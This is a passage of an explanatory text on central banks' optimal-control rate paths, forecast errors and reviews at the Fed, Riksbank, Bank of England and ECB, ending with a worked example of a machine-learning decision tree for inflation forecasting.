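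Svensson and Tetlow applied the method to the staff's forecast of February 1997. Unemployment was 5.3 per cent, below the 5.6 per cent that the staff took to be the natural rate. The forecast held the policy rate at 5.25 per cent until the end of 1998, and inflation eventually rose to about 3.3 per cent. On the optimal path, the rate rose by about 1.25 points within three quarters and inflation stayed close to 2 per cent. The average loss per quarter on this path was 0.20, compared with 0.66 for Taylor's rule and 1.06 for the extended staff forecast. The optimal path was bound to have the lowest loss, because it was calculated to minimise loss in the same model with the same judgement.

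The judgement turned out to be wrong. A productivity boom was holding down costs, as the staff recognised in their November 1999 forecast. When Svensson and Tetlow repeated the exercise with that forecast and the 1999 version of the model, the best policy for early 1997 was a modest cut, whereas the Fed had raised its rate by a quarter of a point. Taylor's rule did no better, since in February 1997 it implied an even sharper initial rise in rates than the optimizer did. Svensson and Tetlow did not report how the February 1997 path would have performed in the 1999 outlook, which would have been a more revealing test. They recommended computing several paths for different plausible judgements and acknowledged that the method downplays uncertainty about the model itself.

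### The Fed's loss function

The Fed's calculations of 2012 used the same kind of loss function, which Brayton and colleagues write as

loss = Σ 0.99^t [ωπ(π − 2)² + ωu(u − u*)² + ωi(Δi)²]

Here t is the number of quarters from the present, u is the unemployment rate and Δi is the change in the policy rate since the previous quarter. The sum runs over 20 years. The factor 0.99^t makes a miss ten years away count about two thirds as much as the same miss today. The weights ωπ, ωu and ωi are all 1 in the main case. The last term is mainly meant to keep the calculated rate from jumping unrealistically, and a further term (not shown) keeps it from going below zero.

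The calculation also assumes perfect foresight, meaning the committee and the public act as if no more shocks will come. And it assumes full credibility, so investors and the people who set wages and prices know the whole plan and are certain the Fed will carry it out.

Credibility was especially important in 2012 because the Fed could not cut its rate any further and could only change what people expected it to do later. The next table starts from the committee members' projections of September 2012, when unemployment was about 8 per cent. The figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model, Accessible Data* and are for the last quarter of each year.

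| | Policy rate: projected | Policy rate: optimal | Unemployment: projected | Unemployment: optimal | Inflation: projected | Inflation: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 7.00 | 6.65 | 1.82 | 1.99 |
| 2015 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.40 | 5.88 | 1.92 | 2.07 |
| 2016 | 3.01 | 1.25 | 6.00 | 5.37 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| 2018 | 3.94 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 5.35 | 2.01 | 2.27 |

The optimal path begins to rise in early 2016, three quarters after the projected one. The two policy rates are identical until the end of 2014, yet unemployment is already a third of a percentage point lower under the optimal plan, entirely because the central bank promises to keep rates low for longer. Investors who expect low rates in 2016 and 2017 accept a real return on ten-year bonds about 0.4 percentage points lower in 2012, and cheaper long-term credit raises spending immediately.

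The drawback of the plan is some inflation above target later. With a natural rate of unemployment of 5.6 per cent, and leaving out the small term for rate changes, the projected path scores (7.00 − 5.6)² + (1.82 − 2)² = 1.99 for the last quarter of 2014, and the optimal path scores 1.10. At the end of 2018 the scores are 0.01 and 0.14 respectively. Because the formula squares each miss, a large reduction in high unemployment easily outweighs a slight inflation overshoot a few years later.

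### How Yellen used the computed path

Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice-chair, showed model-optimised interest-rate paths in three speeches in 2012. The first, *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy* (Yellen, 2012), started from projections in which the policy rate stayed near zero until late 2014. The optimal path kept the rate near zero until late 2015. Taylor's 1993 rule would have raised it in early 2013, and a variant that responds twice as strongly to slack would have raised it in early 2015.

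She said the calculation depended on one model and on assumptions that might be "quite unrealistic", and that it would be "imprudent to place too much weight on" the result. She also called it "imprudent" to follow any single policy rule mechanically.

*Perspectives on monetary policy* (Yellen, 2012) showed that by June the 1993 rule called for an immediate rise and the variant for one in late 2014, while the optimal path still waited until late 2015. Yellen gave two reasons for preferring a later date than the rules implied. The rules ignored the years in which the Fed had been unable to cut below zero. They also used a fixed estimate of r*, although r* had probably fallen since the housing bust. Both arguments can be understood and disputed without running FRB/US. Two Fed economists had already argued in 2000 that a central bank stuck at zero should later make up for some of the lost stimulus,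 and Yellen used the optimizer to work out what date that argument implied.

The optimal path in Yellen (2012), *Revolution and Evolution in Central Bank Communications*, published that November, kept the interest rate near zero until early 2016, about two quarters longer than bond dealers expected. Yellen said of simple policy rules, "I would never advocate turning over monetary policy to a computer." The Federal Open Market Committee had considered publishing a joint forecast with a path of this kind, but its 19 participants disagreed too much about the economy and the right policy.

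Yellen supported a simpler promise, to keep the rate near zero until unemployment or inflation crossed a stated threshold. The committee adopted one in December 2012, with thresholds of 6.5 per cent for unemployment and 2.5 per cent for forecast inflation. Unlike a path of dates and rates, such a promise automatically ends sooner if the economy recovers faster than expected.

The public probably never believed in the inflation overshoot that made the optimal plan work. At a press conference in December 2013, a reporter asked Ben Bernanke why anyone should think the Fed was following an optimal-control policy when its own forecasts did not show inflation returning to 2 per cent by 2016. Bernanke replied that the forecasts were individual estimates and that inflation would be slow to rise even under optimal control, according to the transcript in Wrightson ICAP's *Optimal control*. The 2012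 plan, however, had inflation above target from early 2015.

### What moved the optimal path

Brayton and colleagues then changed the ingredients one at a time. The table gives their results for the last quarter of 2016.

| What they changed | Policy rate | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25 | 5.37 | 2.12 |
| Unemployment counts ten times as much | 0.34 | 5.23 | 2.29 |
| Inflation counts ten times as much | 1.76 | 5.58 | 2.06 |
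| Rate changes count a tenth as much | 0.49 | 5.33 | 2.13 |
| The 2014 version of FRB/US replaces the 2012 version | 0.86 | 5.31 | 2.12 |
| Unemployment falls faster, about as it really did | 3.26 | 5.18 | 2.21 |

With a weight of 10 on unemployment, the first rise comes three quarters later than in the main case. Reducing the weight on rate changes to 0.1 also delays it by three quarters, but hardly affects unemployment or inflation, because the rate then climbs faster. The economists had included the rate-change term for convenience, but it changed the date of the first rise, the figure investors cared about most.

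The outlook made the biggest difference. If the committee had foreseen how quickly unemployment would fall, its rate would have been 3.26 per cent by the end of 2016 instead of 1.25. Similarly, in the exercise for 1997, better information about productivity turned a rise into a cut. The comparison is a little unfair to the optimizer, since any policymaker with the better forecast would also have wanted a higher rate. But it suggests that the committee would have gained little by arguing about the weights.

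Between 2012 and 2014, the staff had made a fairly small change to the model, revising the wage and price equations so that inflation responded less to slack, and less persistently. Brayton and colleagues warn that models with different assumptions about expectations or banks could produce larger changes.

The final recalculation used the model and projections of September 2014. The optimal path now started to rise before the projected one, in the last quarter of 2014, and inflation approached 2 per cent from below without overshooting. The penalty on rate changes explains the early start. A rise of two percentage points incurs a penalty of 4 × 0.5² = 1 if the central bank spreads it over four quarters, but only 8 × 0.25² = 0.5 over eight, so the optimal path starts to rise early and climbs slowly. With a weight of 0.1 on rate changes, both paths started to rise in the same quarter.

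### Why the 2012 plan would not have lasted

If everything had gone exactly as the 2012 plan assumed, the policy rate at the end of 2017 would have been 2.92 per cent, with inflation at 2.21 per cent and unemployment at 5.23 per cent, below its natural rate. Both inflation and unemployment would have been reasons to raise the rate faster. The only argument for keeping it low would have been the promise to do so, but the cheap long-term credit that the promise was meant to create would already have had its effect in 2012 to 2015. A committee that ran the optimizer again would therefore have abandoned the plan. Investors who expected this in 2012 would not have accepted lower returns on long-term bonds. Kydland and Prescott had described this problem of time inconsistency.

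Brayton and colleagues distinguish breaking the promise from changing the plan in response to news. If unemployment falls unexpectedly fast, the committee can raise the rate earlier without breaking its promise, since a sensible plan would have allowed for that. Changing the plan destroys the benefit only when the committee no longer wants to keep its promise. In practice, outsiders would struggle to tell which kind of change they were seeing. By the third quarter of 2014 unemployment was 6.2 per cent, against 6.9 in the plan, which was a reason to raise the rate earlier. But inflation was 1.5 per cent instead of 2.0, which was a reason to wait.

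The Fed raised its rate in December 2015, almost exactly when it would have under the 2012 plan. The match was largely luck, since unemployment was by then 5 per cent, nearly a point lower than in the plan, and inflation was well under 1 per cent instead of just over 2.

John Williams's simulations with Athanasios Orphanides had shown optimal control failing when people have to learn. In a February 2016 remark reproduced by Wrightson ICAP, he made a simpler case against it, saying the danger was that "we'll believe our theories and our models too much".

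### The dispute at the Riksbank

In 2007 Svensson joined the six-member board of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, as a deputy governor. That year the bank began publishing a forecast of its own policy rate for the next three years, so at each meeting the board had to agree on the rate's future path as well as its current level.

Swedish output fell by 6 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2009, then recovered faster than in most other countries. The Riksbank's board raised its rate from 0.25 per cent in June 2010 to 2 per cent in July 2011. *Review of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2010-2015* (Goodfriend and King, 2015), which an American economist and a former governor of the Bank of England wrote for the Swedish parliament, sets out how board members voted in September 2010.

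| | Policy rate in September 2010 | Policy rate three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| Karolina Ekholm | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| Lars Svensson | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| What happened | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Svensson based his dissents on simulations with the bank's own models. He compared the majority's path with a lower one and argued that the lower path would bring inflation closer to 2 per cent and reduce unemployment. This argument was stronger than most that rely on an optimizer, because if one path does better on both targets, nobody has to decide how much each target should count.

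He and Ekholm also had good reason to distrust the majority's forecast. The Riksbank assumed that interest rates abroad would rise much faster than financial markets expected, and it was too optimistic about growth in the euro area. Goodfriend and King blame these assumptions for inflation forecasts that proved much too high.

The simulations had a weakness too, because they assumed that everyone believed the published path. In July 2010, when the majority's path reached 3.8 per cent after three years, market prices implied only 2.25 per cent. A year later the Riksbank raised its rate, and market rates for the next year or so fell by almost half a point. Credit was therefore cheaper than the majority intended, and Svensson could not blame the disappointing results on a path that borrowers and lenders had ignored. Ekholm was the member who stressed this credibility problem.

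### Household debt

From 2012 the argument increasingly concerned household debt. House prices and borrowing were rising, and the majority kept the policy rate higher than the inflation forecast alone would have justified. At one meeting Svensson voted to cut the rate by half a point and Ekholm by a quarter. The other four members outvoted them, arguing that high debt could make unemployment worse, according to Central Banking's *Riksbank doves defeated on rate cuts despite broad support for easing*. In April 2013 the board again left the rate at 1 per cent. Most members thought rising debt increased the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment and of lasting difficulty in meeting the inflation target, according to RTTNews' *Riksbank policymakers worried over high household debt minutes show*.

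The loss function included unemployment and inflation but not debt. By the majority's reasoning, debt did not need its own term, because the harm it caused would eventually appear as unemployment and low inflation. The problem was that the model had no equation linking debt to the risk of a crisis. An optimizer would therefore not penalize a policy for doubling household debt if inflation and unemployment stayed on course for the next three years.

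Svensson replied that the policy rate has a relatively large effect on inflation and unemployment but can't noticeably reduce the risks of debt, according to RTTNews' *Riksbank's Svensson*. He said the authorities should use other tools, such as limits on mortgages relative to the value of the house. He later argued that a higher rate could even raise the ratio of debt to income. If a household owes 170 and earns 100, and tighter policy lowers its debt by 1 per cent and its income by 2 per cent, the ratio rises from 170 to almost 172 per cent.

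The majority could have responded by estimating the benefit of a higher policy rate. Suppose a crisis would add 5 points to unemployment, and a higher rate adds half a point for the same length of time. The higher rate then has to make the crisis at least ten percentage points less likely to keep average unemployment from rising. A loss function that squares unemployment would give the crisis more weight. Goodfriend and King found that nobody produced evidence on the size of these costs and benefits, and that the majority never set out its concern within a clear framework. Both sides relied on models, which helped the minority because the models left out what worried the majority.

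Svensson's alternative was only partly available. Sweden's financial supervisor had limited new mortgages to 85 per cent of a home's value in 2010, but the government did not formally decide until December 2013 who should have wider powers over such risks. Members of the majority told Goodfriend and King they felt they should act on debt if nobody else would.

### What happened, and how each side read it

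Svensson left the board in 2013. Swedish inflation was below 1 per cent that year and the next, even excluding the direct effect of falling mortgage rates. In July 2014 the board cut the rate by half a point to 0.25 per cent, outvoting the governor, Stefan Ingves, who wanted a smaller cut. Household debt was then about 175 per cent of disposable income, according to Gulf News' *Swedish central bank sees room for new rate cut if inflation lags*. In October the board voted unanimously to cut the rate to zero (RTTNews' *Riksbank chief says no need for further monetary policy measures* reports the minutes). In 2015 it cut the rate below zero and began to buy government bonds.

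The majority had therefore accepted lower rates than Svensson had asked for, while debt was still high. The board explained in the Riksbank's *The Executive Board's consultation response* (2016) that it had cut rates "at a slightly slower pace" because of household debt, and that this was justified as long as people trusted the inflation target. When inflation stayed low and expectations fell, the board said, it had to put protecting the target first.

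Goodfriend and King thought the majority had been slow to cut rates, especially in 2013, but defended the increases of 2010 and 2011 as reasonable on the information available. In *Response to Goodfriend and King's review of Riksbank monetary policy 2010-2015*, Svensson agreed with the criticism but rejected the defence. He accused the majority of deliberately using over-optimistic inflation forecasts to justify a higher rate. He also denied that he and Ekholm had broadly accepted the earlier increases, since they had voted for a lower rate or path at every meeting. In *Two serious mistakes in the Goodfriend and King review*, he complained that the reviewers had never properly evaluated those increases.

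Per Jansson, a deputy governor, defended the 2010 rate increases in an interview quoted in *Hawks try to rewrite history*, a post on the blog The Money Illusion. He said growth was about 6 per cent, inflation was around 2 per cent and household credit was growing by about 9 per cent, so the increases were "mostly about normal things that central banks look at". Those figures make the first increases look ordinary, but they are a weaker defence of a path to 3.8 per cent, which investors did not believe even then.

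Svensson also claimed more broadly that the Riksbank's policy had put an average of 38,000 more people out of work each year between 1997 and 2011. Andersson and Jonung (2014), in *The Return of the Original Phillips curve*, called this misleading. Svensson held that the 2 per cent target had anchored inflation expectations, and they rejected that. In the invented Phillips curve used earlier, inflation equals expected inflation plus 6 minus unemployment. If inflation stays at 1.4 per cent while people keep expecting 2, unemployment stays at 6.6 per cent. If they come to expect 1.4, unemployment returns to 6.

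The housing crash that the majority feared did not happen in the five years before the review, but it may still have been reasonable to guard against one. The case against the majority is that it did so without estimating the harm its policy would do to the economy or showing that the policy would reduce the risk.

Goodfriend and King sharply criticised both camps. They found that members rarely challenged the simulations, although the models behind them could not have predicted the 2008 crisis. The models also always showed inflation returning to 2 per cent in the medium term, which made repeated misses look harmless. They wrote that choosing the "so-called optimal policy" in a model with the wrong structure "can lead to serious mistakes".

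### Consulting, overruling and publishing

Fed policymakers received the computed path along with other briefing material and could vote as they liked. The briefing papers stayed confidential for about five years, so outsiders knew of the 2012 paths mainly because Yellen chose to show them. In 2014 the Fed published FRB/US programs, including one for optimal control, which allowed others to repeat the calculation with different weights.

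The Riksbank's majority overruled the model-based case for lower rates but published the path it preferred. Anyone could compare that path with market rates and see that investors disagreed. Goodfriend and King recommended that the bank explain such differences in every monetary policy report. The board was willing to do so only sometimes, though it agreed to review its experience of publishing the path. Goodfriend and King also saw a drawback to publication, because members could settle a dispute by changing the forecast for the rate three years ahead instead of the current rate.

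Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, came closest to publishing how its optimizer arrived at a rate path. It had published its own interest-rate path since 2005, along with criteria for a good one. From 2012 the criteria were that the path should bring inflation back to target, balance inflation against output, and be robust, which included limiting the build-up of financial imbalances such as excessive debt. The corresponding loss function added a penalty for keeping the policy rate far from its normal level. The bank published charts of the paths under the first criterion alone, the first two, and all three, so readers could see how much the concern about debt raised the rate and how much worse the outcomes for inflation and output were as a result.

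The added penalty was still a crude substitute for a theory of debt and crises. It treated any rate below normal as a risk, whether or not households were borrowing heavily, and it required an estimate of the normal rate, r*. If r* had fallen further than the bank realised, the penalty would have kept the policy rate too high even with no debt problem.

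## The inflation of 2021–2023 and the reviews of forecasting

The Riksbank's inflation forecasts were too high for much of the 2010s. In 2021 and 2022 it underestimated inflation, as most other central banks did, and its errors were several times larger than before.

| Forecast | Predicted inflation | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Fed committee in December 2020, for the end of 2021 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
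| Fed committee in December 2021, for the end of 2022 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| European Central Bank (ECB) staff in December 2020, for 2021 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| ECB staff in December 2021, for 2022 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Bank of England in August 2021, for the last quarter of 2021 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Bank of England in August 2021, for the last quarter of 2022 | 2.6 | 10.8 |

The Fed's figures are medians of its committee members' individual forecasts. Its staff's forecasts from 2021 were still confidential in early December 2026.

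The Bank of England's largest error in forecasting inflation was 8.2 percentage points, according to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). In August 2021, the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4 per cent and return to the 2 per cent target by the end of 2023. The Bank first raised its interest rate in December 2021, the Fed in March 2022 and the ECB in July 2022.

### Why the forecasts were too low

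Energy was the biggest cause of the forecast error in Britain. Central banks mostly take future oil and gas prices from financial markets, and market prices in August 2021 did not reflect Russia's later invasion of Ukraine. The Bank of England's forecast assumed a gas price 77 per cent below the actual price a year later. When Bank staff reran the forecast with the true energy prices, these accounted for about 4 points of the 8.2-point error. Other global prices explained most of the rest.

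In his speech *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee (and not the Taylor of the Taylor rule), argued that nobody could have seen the future. He compared calling the forecasts a failure to grading this week's homework with last week's answer key.

The defence is good but incomplete, because the 2021 models would have forecast too little inflation even with perfect knowledge of world prices. For the energy test, the staff used a model they had since rebuilt to handle energy better. To explain the effect of global export prices, they also had to add an amount beyond what the 2021 models produced, which they estimated from prices in the same episode.

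In a similar test, the ECB economist Matteo Ciccarelli reran the December 2021 forecast in ECB-BASE, the bank's semi-structural model, using the energy and food prices that followed. In his lecture slides, *Central Banking economic modelling for forecasting and policy analysis* (2026), he asks whether the ECB could have done better with one of its core models and answers "YES". That answer is generous, because nobody had those prices in December 2021. He also lists stronger transmission from costs to other prices among the remaining sources of error.

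That stronger transmission is to be expected after a very large shock. Firms that normally reprice once a year may do so every few months when their costs jump, and a linear model cannot capture that change. In the three-equation DSGE model, raising the share of firms that can reprice in each period from a third to a half triples the effect of the same cost pressure on inflation. Economists had estimated their models on decades in which costs moved little, so they had little evidence of how firms would respond to a rise of several hundred per cent in gas prices.

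Energy prices then fell, but the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation and wages two and three years ahead were still too low. One likely reason is that people in COMPASS, the Bank's main DSGE model, are certain that the central bank will do whatever is needed to hit its target. Their long-run inflation expectations are therefore fixed at 2 per cent, and inflation in the model always returns to target.

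Suppose inflation starts at 10 per cent, and a model assumes that 30 per cent of any excess over the target remains after a year, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

| Year | Forecast made a year earlier | Actual inflation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Every forecast is too low, but the errors shrink each year, so the forecaster may think the problem is going away. If inflation had started below 2 per cent, every forecast would have been too high. The ECB's record fits this pattern. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, a Bank working paper, cites a study which found that ECB forecasts were more likely to be too high when inflation was below target, and too low when it was above.

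Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that too much faith in "anchored expectations" led the Bank to call the rise in inflation temporary. But that assumption had fitted more than two decades of data. British inflation did return to about 2 per cent in mid-2024 without mass unemployment, although the models were wrong about how long it would take.

### Bernanke's comparison of central banks

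In the summer of 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. He and his team held about 60 interviews with individuals and small groups, and he spent three weeks at the Bank before its rate decision of November 2023. The review, published in April 2024, compared the Bank's forecast errors with those of other central banks, using the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The figures below are for forecasts of inflation one year ahead, in percentage points.

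| Central bank | 2015–2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Euro area | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |

Forecast accuracy in the calm years did not predict accuracy during the inflation. Sweden went from having the most accurate forecasts to having the least accurate, and Norway rose from last place to second.

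The type of model doesn't explain the ranking either. Canada relied mainly on a semi-structural model, and Norway and New Zealand on DSGE models. Differences in energy supply probably mattered more, and Bernanke warns that the shocks were harder to predict in some countries than in others.

Private forecasters of British inflation did no better. Their typical error in the later period was 4.67 points, and the correlation between their errors and the Bank of England's was 0.97. Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable and that there was little reason to single out the Bank. Errors this similar could also come from a shared mistake, and he allowed for that, writing that any faults of method belonged to central banks in general.

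### COMPASS, old software and layers of judgement

Bernanke was much more critical of how the Bank of England produced its forecasts. COMPASS was officially the central model, but it had no detailed energy or financial sector, and its forecasts returned to normal too quickly after a shock. The staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of interest rates, a large part of what a central bank needs a model for, and used a separate model of households, companies and banks instead. They used COMPASS mainly to combine the results of other models with human judgements and to keep the accounts consistent.

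The software made this harder. Finding a data series or drawing a chart could take several extra steps and programs, and staff often copied results from one model to another by hand. With a new forecast due every quarter, they had little time to re-estimate the models or find out why earlier forecasts had failed.

Each forecast also started from the previous one. The staff added the latest data, and the committee added new judgements to those it had made in earlier rounds. Some of these judgements were sensible. For example, committee members had noticed that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly than the models implied, and they raised the forecasts accordingly. But if members have to make such a correction every quarter, the wage equation probably needs to be revised. The staff kept records of the judgements but had no system that could easily show how much each one had contributed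 to a forecast error.

Some published forecasts differed from what the committee expected. By convention, the Bank's forecasts assumed that the policy rate would follow market prices and that the government would do only what it had announced. Its August 2022 forecast of high inflation and a long recession therefore assumed that the government would not help households with their energy bills, which hardly anybody believed. In November 2022 the Bank again forecast a long recession, which did not happen. It did so largely because markets expected the policy rate to rise further than the committee probably did, as the governor explained at the press conference.

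### Scenarios in place of fan charts

Bernanke made twelve recommendations. The first group concerned software, staff and models, and included replacing or thoroughly rebuilding COMPASS. A new system should allow long-run inflation expectations to move away from the target, and allow higher prices to push up wages as well as higher wages to push up prices.

Bernanke also wanted the committee to look regularly at alternative scenarios. These would compare different paths for the policy rate, show the damage from a particular shock, such as higher energy prices, or show what would happen if the committee were wrong about how the economy works. The staff could also rerun old forecasts to separate errors of judgement from errors in the assumed energy prices or interest rates. The Bank's staff already gave the committee optimal-control calculations, each based on one model and one loss function,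 but Bernanke thought members also needed to see how alternative policies would turn out.

He recommended abolishing the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of probable outcomes around the forecast. Committee members widened or tilted the fans with little or no quantitative analysis, so the charts looked more precise than they were. The Bank also drew the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment separately, although a higher risk of inflation should usually change the other two. Journalists rarely printed the charts.

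Critics wanted Bernanke to go further. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarised the reactions of people who follow the Bank closely, and report much discussion of what the review left open, including whether the committee should publish the rate path it prefers, as Norway and Sweden do, or give the staff ownership of the forecast. Bernanke had discussed publishing a rate path but made no formal recommendation on it. Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called the review "a huge missed opportunity" in the title of his contribution to *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell's collection of responses. In the same volume, Tomasz Wieladek of T. Rowe Price warned that guidance based on scenarios might raise the return that investors demand for risk.

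Before Bernanke reported, the consultancy Cebr argued in *Bank of England review into forecast failings must focus on the people* (2023) that examining models and processes would do nothing to prepare the Bank for the next upheaval. Bernanke did look at the staff, and found that they had been in their current jobs for only about three years on average. He did not assess whether the committee had made good decisions, because his terms of reference excluded that question.

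The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve recommendations on the day the review came out. It agreed that fan charts had failed to explain risks to the public, but said it would need to consider carefully whether scenarios were an adequate substitute.

### What Stockton had already found

David Stockton, a former director of research at the Fed, had already reviewed the same Bank committee's forecasts in 2012. He found that they were noticeably worse than before the financial crisis and slightly worse than outsiders' forecasts, and that they persistently tended to overestimate growth and underestimate inflation, according to Central Banking's *Stockton review finds Bank of England’s forecasting ability wanting*. City A.M.'s *Bank told forecasts are flawed* reported that he also wanted more experienced staff and more attention to committee members who disagreed with the consensus.

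Bernanke credits Stockton with several of the points in his own review. Both thought the Bank changed its forecasts too gradually and gave its economists too little reason to build up experience in one subject. Both recommended publishing alternative scenarios. The Bank published two in 2015, one with cheaper oil and one with a larger labour supply, but used scenarios only occasionally after that.

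The Bank of England's response to Stockton had also included a more thorough evaluation of past forecasts, according to its paper *Understanding the MPC's forecast performance since mid-2010*. Eleven years later, the Bank was again asked to trace its errors to their sources, this time by Bernanke. Much of the delay probably occurred because the Bank had a deadline for each quarterly forecast but none for making these improvements.

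Stockton found in 2012 that the Bank's forecasts were slightly worse than those of outside forecasters, but in the years Bernanke examined they were about as good.

### The Bank of England's forecasts by 2026

The Bank kept COMPASS but rebuilt it, and in February 2025 began using a version with a better treatment of energy. In its policy tools, it also adjusted how quickly interest rates affect the economy. The published forecast, previously the committee's "best collective judgement", is now a staff proposal that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline. This comes fairly close to the vote on the forecast that Stockton had suggested and the Bank rejected at the time.

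In January 2026 the Bank published its first Forecast Evaluation Report, with its code and a technical paper on the method, *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026). The report compares the Bank's forecasts since 2015 with those of outsiders and three models, each using only the data available at the time. No alternative was better overall. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Laura Coroneo, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion about the inflation forecasts.

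Judgement clearly helped the Bank's forecasts for the very near term, but there is less evidence that it helped further ahead. During the pandemic the staff could see that shops were shut, and over the whole decade the models' errors for growth in the current quarter were about three times as large as the Bank's. But COMPASS without any added judgement predicted inflation as accurately as the Bank a year ahead, and slightly better two and three years ahead. The test favours COMPASS, because it used the rebuilt version, whose designers already knew about the energy shock. A simple equation using only past unemployment predicted unemployment better than the Bank did up to a year ahead. The Bank had been predicting too much unemployment since before 2015.

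Alan Taylor thinks the assumption about market interest rates continued to distort the forecasts. Market rates can include a reward for risk, so they may be higher than the policy rate investors expect. If the forecast assumes those higher rates, the model predicts weak spending and inflation below target. The published forecasts nevertheless showed inflation close to 2 per cent after two or three years, which was possible in COMPASS only with a continuing source of extra demand. That demand didn't appear, and between February 2025 and February 2026 the Bank repeatedly had to lower its inflation forecast and raise its estimate of spare capacity. Taylor had often voted for lower rates than the majority, so this explanation favours his own position. But Bernanke had described the same mechanism, in which judgements compensated for an assumption that the committee did not believe.

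The Bank of England's February 2026 report still had a central forecast and an annex of policy simulations. In April, the Bank replaced the central forecast with three scenarios because of the war in Iran, according to Reuters (2026). In the mildest, energy prices followed the futures markets and households cut back their spending, so inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 per cent and then fell slightly below 2 per cent. The April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) records that the committee voted 8–1 to hold its rate at 3.75 per cent.

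Taylor defended both the central forecast and the fan chart two months later. A fan chart at least gives probabilities, while the April scenarios did not show which outcome the Bank thought most likely. This matters because the committee can set only one rate. Suppose the right rate is 3.5 per cent in a mild scenario and 5 per cent in a severe one. The weighted average is 3.65 per cent if the severe scenario has a 10 per cent chance, and 4.1 per cent if it has a 40 per cent chance. Members must have had weights like these in mind when they voted, but the report did not give them.

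### The models at the ECB and the Fed

In March 2026 the ECB kept a central forecast and added an adverse and a severe scenario for the war. It also raised the central forecast slightly by hand, in case a large energy shock had more effect than its models' usual estimates, and assumed a stronger effect in both scenarios. These changes apply the lesson of 2022. But the ECB calculated the scenarios as if monetary policy would not respond, and Bernanke had pointed out that leaving out the response exaggerates the harm from a shock.

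According to Ciccarelli, the ECB does not aim to build one model that includes everything. Its main models are a DSGE model of the euro area, ECB-BASE, and a multi-country version of ECB-BASE. It also uses statistical models, specialised models and, more recently, machine learning. To see how far the models agree, he compares their predictions for output and inflation after the same quarter-point change in the policy rate. He also compares the results with those of a range of DSGE models from euro area central banks and with estimates from published statistical studies.

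This comparison shows which models are unusual, but not which are right. Economists tend to adjust a model until its answers look normal, as Jon Faust complained in 2005, so some of the agreement comes from these adjustments. The published studies may also be a poor standard. One of Ciccarelli's sources is a forthcoming paper titled *The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices*.

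British estimates of how much interest rates affect prices still differ by a factor of about three, so a central bank that wants to lower prices by 1 per cent might need to raise rates by one percentage point or by more than three. ECB staff estimates in Ciccarelli's slides also suggest that rate changes have less effect when the economy is very uncertain, because households and firms put off borrowing and investing whatever the rate. He concludes that policymakers now look for a policy that works in many conditions and worry less about finding the optimal one.

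FRB/US was still one of the Fed's key models in January 2026. Bodenstein (2026), in *Research and Structural Macroeconomic Modeling at the Federal Reserve*, lists it alongside SIGMA (the Board's multi-country model) and the regional Feds' DSGE models, and writes that "no single macro model fits all purposes". The staff use the models mainly to explore risks to the forecast and to compare strategies for the policy rate, including simple rules and optimal control. They revise the models in response to new data, research or policy questions, without a formal process. Bodenstein's examples from the committee's briefing papers date from 2018 and 2019, so they cannot show what policy the models implied when inflation began to rise sharply.

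## Machine-learning forecasts inside central banks, from 2022

At the end of 2022, when euro area inflation was several points above forecast, the ECB began using a quantile regression forest, a machine-learning model that contains no theory of how households or firms behave. Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer searches past data for patterns instead of fitting an equation that an economist has written down. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model helps staff produce the short-term inflation forecast and judge the risks around it.

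Economists still choose the candidate variables for the ECB's forest. The list of 60 was inspired by the Phillips curve and includes only variables the staff already followed. They cover inflation expectations, costs such as wages and raw materials, economic activity, and financial conditions.

### From a tree to a forest

A forest is a set of decision trees, each of which sorts past periods into groups using yes-or-no questions about them. The following figures are invented. The third column is the percentage of firms that expect to raise prices minus the percentage that expect to cut them.

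| Quarter | Wage growth | Price expectations | Core inflation six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 5 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.9 | 28 | 0.9 |
| C | 2.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| D | 2.4 | 30 | 1.1 |
| E | 3.3 | 8 | 2.3 |
| F | 4.1 | 12 | 2.5 |
| G | 3.6 | 35 | 3.1 |
| H | 4.4 | 40 | 3.3 |

The computer tries every cut-off for both variables and keeps the one that makes inflation most similar within each group. Before any split, the squared distances from average inflation add up to 7.2. A split at wage growth of about 3 per cent reduces the total to 0.72, while the best split on price expectations reduces it only to 2.69, so the tree splits on wages first. The computer then splits the high-wage quarters again, at a price-expectations figure of about 24. This gives the tree three end groups, or leaves, with average inflation of 1.0, 2.4 and 3.2 per cent. If wages are growing by 4 per cent and price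 expectations stand at 36, the tree forecasts inflation of 3.2 per cent.

In this tree, price expectations matter only when wages are growing fast. A linear equation would give them the same effect in every quarter, unless an economist thought to add the exception.

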